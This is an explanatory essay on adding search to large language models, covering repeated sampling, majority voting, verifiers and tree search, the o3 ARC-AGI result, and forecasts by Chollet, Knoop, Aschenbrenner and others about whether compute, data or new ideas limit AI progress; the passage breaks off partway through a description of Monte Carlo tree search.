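# Search in large language models, and whether compute and data now limit AI capability

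## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models are programs that continue a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Search is a much older artificial intelligence technique in which a program generates several candidate answers or steps, evaluates them, and uses the result to decide what to keep or try next. Chess programs have used search since the 1950s, but language models wrote one answer from beginning to end for most of their history.

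On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Using a very large amount of computation, it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a program can adapt to new problems. Some forecasters concluded that adding search to language models had turned out easier than sceptics such as Chollet expected. They also concluded that compute (the amount of calculation available to a developer) and data, rather than missing ideas, now limit how capable AI becomes.

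Hardly anyone explicitly put the two ideas together, so they have to be pieced together from remarks such as those under *o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there reasoned that if o3 was little more than its predecessor, o1, making repeated attempts, then simple additions could bring large gains much faster than training a new model. Another concluded that training systems costing $100–200 billion "are now a go". Chollet took nearly the opposite lesson about limits from the same result. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written for ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, he called o3 a genuine breakthrough, but one that nobody could have reached by applying more compute to the older GPT-4. He wrote, "Further progress is about new ideas." Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the words "search", "easy" and "limit", each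 of which people used in several senses.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed stack of layers that multiply and add, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The layers multiply by numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter in use, so a model using 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token, whether the question is easy or hard. A model that has to answer immediately can therefore do little extra calculation for a harder question. It can do more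 only by writing more tokens first or by running more than once. The intermediate text it writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought.

Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has had no further training for reasoning or conversation. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI built o3 in this order, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to write long chains of thought that improve its answers.

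Inference is the use of a finished model, usually without changing its weights, and inference compute (or test-time compute) is the computation used to answer a question. Reinforcement learning (RL) and search both use what researchers call a reward, but in different ways. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an RL reward is used to change the weights, and so the model's behaviour on later problems, whereas a search reward guides work on one problem without changing the weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, but adds that it is not strict, since a developer can train a model on what a search has found.

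A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but pays for inference with each question. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded from this that inference compute would never grow by as many orders of magnitude as training compute had. Others replied that a costly search can also be a one-off expense if its successful results become training data for a cheaper model. This technique, called distillation, trains a model on another model's outputs so that it reaches similar answers with less computation.

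### The parts of a search

Every search has a generator that proposes candidates, an evaluator that scores them, and a rule for what to expand or keep. In chess, the generator lists the legal moves, of which there are about 35 in a typical position. A simple evaluator counts the pieces left on each side. The rule determines which lines of play to follow further and which to drop.

Without a good rule for choosing which moves to explore, a program has too many lines to examine. Looking four moves ahead, two for each player, means about 1.5 million lines in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go, where roughly 250 moves are available at each turn. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, but the same approach fell far short of the best Go players. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural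 network both to suggest promising moves and to estimate who is winning. Its search rule is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows the line that looks best so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried, adds a new position at the end, scores it, and updates the estimates for every move along the way. After many repetitions, it has spent most of its effort on the few most promising lines.

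With text, the language model is the generator. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token continuations, nearly all of them nonsense, and the model narrows that space. Designers also have to choose what counts as one move. Wei and colleagues describe systems in which a move is a single step of reasoning, and others in which each candidate is a complete solution and a move rewrites it. Smaller moves allow earlier correction but multiply the branches, which takes more compute.

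A verifier evaluates a language model's work. It may be a proof checker, a set of unit tests for a computer program, a separately trained scoring model or the model itself. Its accuracy determines how much search is worth doing. A commenter under *o3* gave a toy model in which the verifier's score for each candidate is the candidate's true quality plus an error. If the best candidates have qualities of 99.6, 99.4, 98, 97 and 96, a verifier with errors of about 0.5 cannot reliably tell the top two apart, but one with errors of about 0.05 can. Generating ten thousand candidates instead of five helps only if the verifier can detect the smaller differences among the best of them. The commenter guessed that errors would be tiny in mathematics, larger in programming, and larger again for something like a business plan.

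### Three meanings of "adding search"

The simplest method is to sample many answers from the model, without changing it, and choose one with a verifier or a majority vote. Voting needs no verifier, but it works only when the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 15% of the time and its most common wrong answer 10% of the time, with the remaining answers scattered. Six samples will often fail to show which of the two is more common. In 1,024 samples, the correct answer should win by about 154 votes to 102.

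A more elaborate method guides a search through an explicit tree of steps, as AlphaZero does. Software outside the model records partial solutions, has a verifier score them, and prompts the model to extend the promising ones. Chollet guessed that o3 did something similar, using an evaluator model to guide a search through possible chains of thought. He regarded such chains as programs in ordinary language, and thought their weakness was that another model has to judge them and may be wrong on unfamiliar problems, whereas a computer can run a real program and compare its output with the puzzle's examples.

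The remaining possibility is to use RL to train a model to explore within one chain of thought, so that it tries an approach, notices a mistake, goes back and tries another. The model proposes steps, judges them and decides when to turn back in the text itself, without an outside program that keeps a tree. This still fits the definition of search, although the model learns the procedure in training instead of following one that a person wrote.

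The public did not know in December 2024 which of these o3 used. *o3, Oh My*, a collection of reactions from 30 December, quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI describing o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling that training further. In the same collection, the researcher known as Davidad stated that o1 did no tree search when answering but left open whether o3 did, and the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad suspected that o3 used search in the style of AlphaZero. According to a rumour in the LessWrong thread, o3's expensive setting merely collected about a thousand separate chains of thought and took the most common answer.

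ARC Prize's figures fit the rumour rather well. On its 100 semi-private puzzles, o3 wrote 33.5 million tokens when it took 6 samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion when it took 1,024. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra tokens came from more attempts, not longer ones. Each sample could still contain a hidden tree search, but the totals can be explained without one. The number of attempts cannot fully explain o3's performance, because o3 was already far ahead of o1 with six samples. It had most likely learned to explore within its chain of thought, with repeated sampling added on top.

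Results on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, support the same conclusion. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on it, reported that o1-preview, an early release of o1, solved about 2% of the problems in one attempt and about 6% when any success in eight attempts counted. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3 with a single submitted answer. These results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI also said that it had used aggressive inference settings, and the submitted answer may have come from many hidden attempts. Even so, giving o1-preview eight attempts instead of one closed only a small part of the gap to o3's score.

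### Easy to build, cheap to run, general in effect

The claim about search can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Whether search was easy to build depends on how long the work took, how many new ideas it needed, and how soon other teams managed the same. Jason Wei of OpenAI stressed that only three months separated o1 from o3. That gap makes progress look faster than it was, because OpenAI had held o1 back for safety testing but announced o3 before such tests. Reports of a precursor had also circulated since November 2023, so the effort had lasted more than a year. Quick replication with simple methods would support the claim, while a long period of failed attempts or a method that other teams could not reproduce would count against it.

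Chollet put the cost of a person solving one ARC puzzle at about $5, and ARC Prize later estimated that o3's expensive setting cost $4,560 per puzzle to run. Because prices fall, how accuracy grows with compute matters more than any single price. Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) notes that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of inference compute. Accuracy is roughly a + b log₁₀ C, where C is the compute and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. If b is 10, moving from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times the compute. This relationship appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that brute-force guessing can look much the same, so the line alone is poor evidence of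 skilful search. It makes an educated guess that o1 did better than brute force, though OpenAI's published data could not show by how much.

The sceptics in the LessWrong thread pressed hardest on generality. They observed that o1 was far better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics but not much better at anything else. One of them compared ARC to chess, a closed world where listing and checking possibilities works well, and open-ended science to something even harder to search than Go. If gains appear only where a machine can check the answer, the claim would be true in a narrow sense, but not in the sense most forecasters cared about, which requires comparable gains in other work.

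### What it means for an input to be the limit

A binding constraint is an input whose shortage limits capability, so that more of it alone would raise capability. Suppose capability equals the smaller of two quantities, compute and ideas, measured in a common unit. With 4 units of compute and 10 of ideas, capability is 4. Doubling compute raises it to 8, while doubling ideas does nothing, so only compute binds. Now suppose the inputs can partly replace each other, and capability is the square root of their product. The same quantities give about 6.3, and doubling either one gives about 8.9. Both inputs matter, so it makes little sense to ask which one is *the* limit.

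If compute and data both limit capability, more of either one alone should raise it. This would be true if, for instance, capability were the smaller of ideas and the square root of compute times data. With 9 units of compute, 4 of data and 10 of ideas, capability would be 6, and more compute or more data would raise it, but more ideas would not. If compute and data both quadrupled, the square root would reach 24, and ideas would then limit capability to 10. The claim could not be true if capability were simply the smallest of compute, data and ideas, because at most one input could then be the limit at a time. If compute and data tied for smallest, adding to only one of them would change nothing.

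On this view, Chollet and the forecasters could both be right, but about different periods. Ideas may have been the limit until someone worked out how to train models to produce long chains of thought, and compute may have become the limit after that. The claim would be supported if existing methods kept improving with more compute and data, and if developers with more chips pulled ahead of rivals using the same methods. Large gains from new methods at equal compute would count against it, as would a plateau that continued despite more spending. Fast progress alone is weak evidence either way, because an idea that halves the compute needed for a result has the same effect as doubling the compute.

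A change in the growth rate of compute is more informative. Epoch AI calculated that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would match that of the largest training runs of any kind, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the compute for those runs, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. If compute is what limits progress, the slowdown should come at about that point, unless new methods make up the difference.

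## What was expected before reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Until then, hardly anyone outside a few laboratories had seen a reasoning model at work, so earlier forecasts are a fair guide to how hard people thought it would be to add search to language models. Chollet's forecast was the most detailed. The record mostly supports the usual summary, that he expected this to be hard, but he had also been recommending the work since 2017 and complained that too few people were attempting it, which the summary omits.

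### Chollet's case against scale alone

His argument begins with a definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper in which he introduced ARC, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill at a known task proves little on this view, because a developer can buy it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training on enough examples. The paper's full formula has many terms, but its core is an average over tasks of

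D / (P + E)

where D is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised, P is what it already knew about the task, and E is its experience of the task. Suppose two systems master a task with D = 10 and P = 2. One needs 3 units of experience and scores 2. The other needs 98 and scores 0.1, although both now do the task equally well.

Chollet built ARC to keep P and E small. Each of its 1,000 original puzzles shows an average of 3.3 pairs of grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are designed to require only knowledge that Chollet regards as nearly innate: objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He called his claims highly speculative and acknowledged that the test might fail, recalling that the AI pioneer Allen Newell had hoped in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over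 to other abilities.

An ARC score still measures skill, so it tests the definition only indirectly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. This supports Chollet's view that accuracy and efficiency are separate. However, the survey compared costs, whereas his formula counts knowledge and experience, and a system can learn from few examples while using a lot of computation.

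Chollet's October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* started from word2vec, a system Google researchers built in 2013 to represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. They found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was near "queen". The same shift worked on other male nouns, rather like a very small program. Chollet argued that a large language model learns and stores millions of these "vector programs", most of them far more complicated, such as one that rewrites a poem in another poet's style.

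On this account, a prompt is a database query. The words "rewrite this in the style of" locate a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The store of programs is continuous, so a slightly different wording retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently. A person who tries several wordings is already searching through programs by hand. Chollet presented this as one useful mental model among several, and nobody had found such a store inside a language model. The account did explain why larger models did better on exams, because more parameters and more data meant more stored programs.

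It also implied that a model would fail when it has no suitable program to retrieve, however easy the task. Chollet's favourite example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same. His broader example was ARC, on which GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, while he put average people at about 85%. He added in his AGI-24 conference keynote in August 2024, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, that models' apparent progress in their weak areas came from brittle fixes by human annotators, and that this method does not scale.

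### Where Patel pushed back

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested the argument in June 2024, in the interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He asked why a model needed to cope with unfamiliar tasks if its training covered nearly everything. Chollet answered that the world keeps changing, so no training set can cover what comes next. Patel countered that Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model had learned to translate it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data.

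That reply is weak, because almost any success can be explained that way afterwards. Chollet's argument from ARC was stronger, because he had fixed the test in advance. He also accepted part of Patel's case. He agreed that models generalise to some degree, because limited space forces them to build new programs from pieces of old ones, and that they are at the early end of a spectrum. But he denied that a larger model of the same kind would get far along it. He said that a curve fitted to data can generalise only near that data.

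The best ARC result of the time supported both men's views. Jack Cole had reached about 35% with a language model of 240 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2024. Patel took this as a sign that the benchmark would soon be solved, as others had been. Chollet pointed out that Cole had first trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, then updated its weights on each test puzzle's examples before it tried to solve that puzzle, a technique called test-time training. Without that last step, he said, the score fell to 1 or 2%. So a language model could do well on ARC, but apparently only if it kept learning during the test.

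### What he wanted instead

Chollet's remedy was to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Program synthesis can work from one or two examples, whereas a neural network needs many. But the search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. People who used this method on ARC typically wrote 100 to 200 basic operations by hand. With 150 operations, there are about 76 billion possible sequences of five. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 3,125 sequences would remain.

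In the system he described, one neural network would suggest the next step, and another would judge whether the partial program looked promising or the search should go back. AlphaZero divides the work in much the same way. He had held this idea since at least 2017, when his essay *The future of deep learning* predicted systems that blend search and formal reasoning with learned intuition. The essay named AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as an early example. A companion piece, *The limitations of deep learning*, had already argued that more layers and more training data would only superficially ease the problems of existing methods.

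He had some evidence. The 2019 paper sketched an ARC solver that generates candidate programs and keeps the best three, and he predicted that program synthesis would win the first ARC competition, in 2020. All the winning entries used it. But the top one, a brute-force search with no learned guide, scored only about 20%, so the contest showed that search helped but not how to guide it.

### Hard, neglected or both

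Patel twice described his optimistic friends' opposing view to Chollet. They agreed that scale alone would not be enough, but thought the rest was fairly simple. They expected developers to manage it within a couple of years by using RL to encourage a model to continue along lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers. "It's not a straightforward thing," Chollet said of adding such reasoning. "It is everything." He later said that enlarging the model's memory was the easy part, and called the architecture for deliberate, step-by-step thought "the very hard and unobvious part".

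The common paraphrase is right that Chollet said it would be hard. He said so about both his own preferred design and RL on chains of thought, which is close to what OpenAI was then doing. However, he was less certain than the paraphrase suggests. He and Patel both treated the matter as an intuition, and Chollet said three times that experiments would settle such questions. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, but immediately added that it might happen and that he would want to know how. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles would not impress him. If one reached 80% without training that anticipated the test, he said, the field would quite possibly be on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person.

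Six months later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5%, so Chollet's forecast of the score was wrong. That result doesn't show whether o3 met his condition about training.

He also thought the work was neglected. He told Patel that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years through its secrecy and the rush it had started. In its launch statement, published the same day as the interview, ARC Prize said that progress had stalled and that more scale would not enable language models to learn new skills. It offered more than $1 million to draw people towards other methods.

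Money and attention should produce quick gains on a problem that is mainly neglected, but not on one that is mainly hard. The competition's results suggested that its problem was mainly neglected. The best score rose from 34% at the launch to 46% three months later, according to ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024), and had reached 55.5% by the end of the year. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) credited this partly to test-time training and to program synthesis guided by deep learning, both of which Chollet had praised in June. ARC Prize withdrew its claim that progress had stalled but kept its view that the field needed new ideas.

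On 28 October 2024, some weeks after o1-preview came out, Chollet and Mike Knoop, his partner in the prize and a co-founder of the software company Zapier, updated their forecasts in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). They reported that o1-preview scored 21% on ARC, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Knoop called o1 the biggest real improvement in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2, but listed it among the approaches that could not beat ARC. Chollet wrote that researchers had only begun to explore guided program search, and that it would beat the benchmark within a few years. Knoop expected the winner to be an outsider, "Not a commercial lab training massive models", and thought a model of 7 billion parameters would be enough. In June he had told Patel that ARC would probably take years to beat.

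OpenAI announced o3 less than eight weeks after that update, and Knoop's forecast failed more clearly than Chollet's because Knoop had specified who would succeed and with what.

Knoop and Chollet had also considered brute force. The programmer Ryan Greenblatt had scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the examples, and his accuracy rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. Knoop calculated that beating ARC this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. Going from 2,048 to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so if the target was the prize's 85%, he was assuming a gain of about 2.7 percentage points per doubling. The estimate was reasonable for GPT-4o, but it could not account for a better model, which would start from a higher score and might gain more from each doubling.

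### Other sceptics

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, reached a similar position from different evidence. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached their goal. Performance fell further when they disguised the names of objects and actions, which left the logic of the problems unchanged and would not have affected an ordinary planning program. This fits Chollet's account of retrieval. Kambhampati's remedy was also a form of search, in which the language model proposes plans and a separate, reliable program checks them and returns criticisms. He held that a language model could not do the checking itself, a more precise claim than Chollet's and easier to test.

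Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that models writing one token at a time would go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Reasoning models later learned to notice mistakes and go back, which violates the second assumption. LeCun also wanted search, and his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses among them before acting.

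In June 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post by the researcher Egg Syntax, connected such doubts to forecasts of when AGI would arrive. If language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems, AGI was probably further off than many of the forum's readers believed, unless greater scale or additional software around the model could fix the fault. The post considered both fixes possible.

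Many researchers doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that surveyed 475 experts. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question did not cover how hard it would be to add search, so the result supports Chollet's diagnosis but not his forecast.

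### Those who expected large gains

The most confident forecasts came from people who had watched search transform game-playing programs. Noam Brown had helped build Libratus, which beat leading professionals at poker in 2017 and relied heavily on computation during play. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote that letting a Go program think before each move improved it about as much as 100,000 times more training would. He noted that every such method was specific to its game, but he thought a general version could have huge benefits, even if answers cost a thousand times more. His forecast depended on finding that general method, which Chollet called hard.

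In his essay *AI Search* (2024), Aidan McLaughlin used chess as an example. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, became world champion in 2019. Stockfish, which combined a much smaller neural network with a faster and deeper search, later displaced it. McLaughlin suggested that giving language models search "might upend Scaling Laws", the regular relationship between a model's training compute and its performance, and that the benefits people expected from the giant computing clusters of 2030 might come much sooner. The analogy leaves out the difficulty of evaluating answers, since few questions people ask a language model have a result as undisputed as that of a chess game.

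Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most quantitative case in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model apply abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or room to reason. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use well equal a few minutes of thought, and a 40-hour week equals 240,000 tokens. He suspected that models could learn to use the longer spans through fairly small algorithmic changes, perhaps including some RL. o3 later used roughly 56,000 tokens on each attempt at an ARC puzzle, or about nine hours of thought by his conversion. Patel's friends and Aschenbrenner both named the method and the rough date correctly, and their forecasts look best in hindsight.

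None of these people argued that compute would be the limit once search worked. McLaughlin presented search as a way to avoid waiting for compute, and Aschenbrenner counted unhobbling as a source of progress alongside larger training runs. The clearest early statement about limits came from *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the Chollet interview. One participant reasoned that if scaling language models is enough, progress will be fast but limited by compute and data. If a crucial idea is missing, the participant argued, the world may already have all the compute and data it needs, and AGI could arrive almost overnight once someone has that idea. On this reasoning, Chollet's scepticism made the arrival date of AGI less certain but not necessarily later.

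| Who | Date | Prediction | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | July 2023 | A general form of search would bring huge gains, at a much higher cost per answer | Whether one model improves steadily with inference compute outside games |
| LeCun | 2023 | Errors accumulate, so long answers go wrong | Whether accuracy falls or rises as chains of thought lengthen |
| Kambhampati | February 2024 | Language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves | Success on planning problems with disguised names and no outside checker |
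| Chollet, to Patel | June 2024 | A language model probably will not reach 80% on ARC within a year | The best score on unseen puzzles by June 2025, and whether training anticipated them |
| Patel's friends | June 2024 | RL on correct reasoning will add deliberate thought within a couple of years, fairly easily | How soon several laboratories succeed, and how simple their methods are |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Small algorithmic changes will let models think usefully for far longer | The number of tokens after which further thought stops helping |
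| McLaughlin | 2024 | Search will bring early the gains expected from much larger clusters | Whether a small model with search matches a far larger one without it |
| Chollet, in Knoop and Chollet | October 2024 | Program search guided by deep learning will crack ARC within a few years | Whether the first system to do so searches over programs |
| Knoop, in Knoop and Chollet | October 2024 | An outsider will beat ARC, possibly with a 7-billion-parameter model | Who first passes 85%, and with how large a model |

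## Sampling, voting and tree search around a model

A developer can add sampling, voting or tree search without changing a model's weights. Anyone who could query a model could try these methods before o1 existed, so they are a fair test of how much search alone could improve language models.

### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k:

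pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, 100 attempts include a correct one about 87% of the time. If the chance is 0.1% per attempt, reaching 87% takes about 2,000 attempts.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n samples, counting the correct ones, and calculating the share of all possible groups of k samples that include at least one correct sample. Ten samples, for example, form 120 possible groups of three. If two of the ten are correct, 56 of those groups contain no correct sample, so pass@3 is 64/120, or about 53%.

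*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the main early measurement of repeated sampling. It used up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics, formal proof and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, counting an issue as fixed if any attempt worked. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Unit tests determined which fixes worked, but in ordinary programming such tests often aren't written until after the fix. Sampling a cheaper model could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

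The average success rate is a poor guide to how much more samples will help. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. If p had been 0.02% for every problem, then by the formula it would have solved 86% with 10,000 attempts. So p must have been higher on a few problems and far lower on the rest. Pythia, an older family of open models, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts.

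Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this unevenness affects a benchmark score. On any single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.5, the failure rate halves with each attempt. But if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. The easy problems are soon solved, and the average comes to depend on the hardest ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k, average failure shrinks like k⁻ᵇ when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only then. They found roughly this distribution in the Pythia models' results on competition mathematics.

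Models with more training may also gain more from each extra sample. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits pass@k on short programming problems to both training compute and the number of attempts. The failure rate fell faster with k in models trained with more compute. But Brown and colleagues had found that models from one family had pass@k curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways, as if a better model were worth a fixed multiple of attempts. If the newer fit holds beyond programming, sampling and training each increase the benefit of the other, and it would be a mistake to treat either as an easy replacement for the other.

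All such curves become unreliable beyond the number of attempts actually made. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n samples per problem generally do not determine pass@k for any k above n, however many problems the benchmark has. They constructed two distributions of difficulty that give identical results at 64 samples, but beyond that point failure falls exponentially in one and only as 1/(k + 1) in the other. They also showed that if Brown and colleagues' data had included only 16 samples per problem, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. Only more attempts per problem, or an assumption about the hardest problems, can narrow that range.

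### Greenblatt's programs for ARC

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt applied repeated sampling to ARC puzzles, whose solved examples make an unusually convenient verifier. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote thousands of short programs, each a guess at the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Greenblatt's software ran the programs on the example inputs and compared the results with the known outputs. It then showed GPT-4o where promising programs had gone wrong and had it revise them. Researchers call this cycle of testing and revising a refinement loop.

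He reached about 50% on the public evaluation set of 400 puzzles. The 43% that Knoop later cited came from another version of his method. Jack Cole's 35% came from a hidden set, so comparing it with the 50% does not show which method was better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, on the same public set, GPT-4o scored 9% when answering directly and o1-preview scored 21%.

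This is the best early evidence that search was easy to add. One programmer, using a model anyone could rent, more than doubled the score that OpenAI's first reasoning model would get three months later. But ARC suited the method because its example pairs provide a ready-made test, and ARC Prize pointed out that brute force without any AI could solve at least half the puzzles. Knoop's estimate of how many programs it would take to beat the benchmark extrapolates far beyond the data, and Singh and Singh's result suggests that such estimates may be too high or too low.

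### Voting when nothing can check the answer

Many questions have no test that can check an answer. The usual substitute is a majority vote among samples, which fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, with the rest scattered. The correct answer wins a vote among 100 samples only about 2% of the time, compared with 20% accuracy for a single sample. Adding more samples lowers that chance further, even though at least one of the 100 is almost certain to be correct. Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

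Brown and colleagues saw this happen when they increased the number of samples per competition mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried picking the answer by a plain vote, by a separately trained scoring model, and by a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement with any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

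Some of those correct samples may have been lucky guesses, since a short numerical answer can be right by accident. The researchers read 105 chains of thought that had reached correct answers to easier, school-level problems, and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. This is some evidence that a better judge would have had good solutions to find, at least on those problems.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, reported similar limits for GPT-4o in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of 366 problems that DeepSeek collected from that year's mathematics competitions. Voting over 16 samples hardly helped, although it used about 11,400 tokens per problem. R1 solved 61.8% in single attempts averaging 8,793 tokens. Spending a similar number of tokens on one long chain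 of thought was far more effective, provided the model had learned to use it.

Voting did much more for models that had learned to reason. It raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%, and the score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 from 55.5% to 83.3%. The smaller model's most common answer must often have been correct even when many of its individual answers were wrong, which is when voting works best.

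A scoring model can pick out a rare correct answer that voting would miss, but with enough samples there will also be a rare wrong answer that it scores too highly. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) first drops answers that appear in few samples, then uses the scoring model to choose among the rest. Its theoretical analysis finds that this method can keep its best performance as samples are added, a guarantee that neither voting nor scoring has alone. The method still cannot recover a correct answer that the language model almost never gives.

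### Searching over steps

A program that samples whole answers spends compute on every token that follows an early mistake. Searching over individual steps can catch the mistake sooner, but the program needs a way to judge partial solutions. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the complete answer. Developers can train a process reward model on steps that people have marked as right or wrong. They can also label steps automatically by having the language model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it ends correctly. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists bias in this counting among the known pitfalls. For instance, a bad step can get a good score because the model later recovers from it.

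Beam search is the simplest way to use such scores. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, say four, and has the model write four continuations of each. The program scores the 16 results, keeps the best four and repeats. Ten steps require at most 160 candidates, whereas following all four continuations at every step would produce more than a million complete solutions. The drawback is that beam search never returns to a discarded partial solution, even if it only looked bad at the start.

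Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, can return to a neglected line. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, describe a typical version in which one move is one line of reasoning. A value model, which does a job similar to a process reward model's, estimates how likely a partial solution is to end correctly. Each round has four stages:

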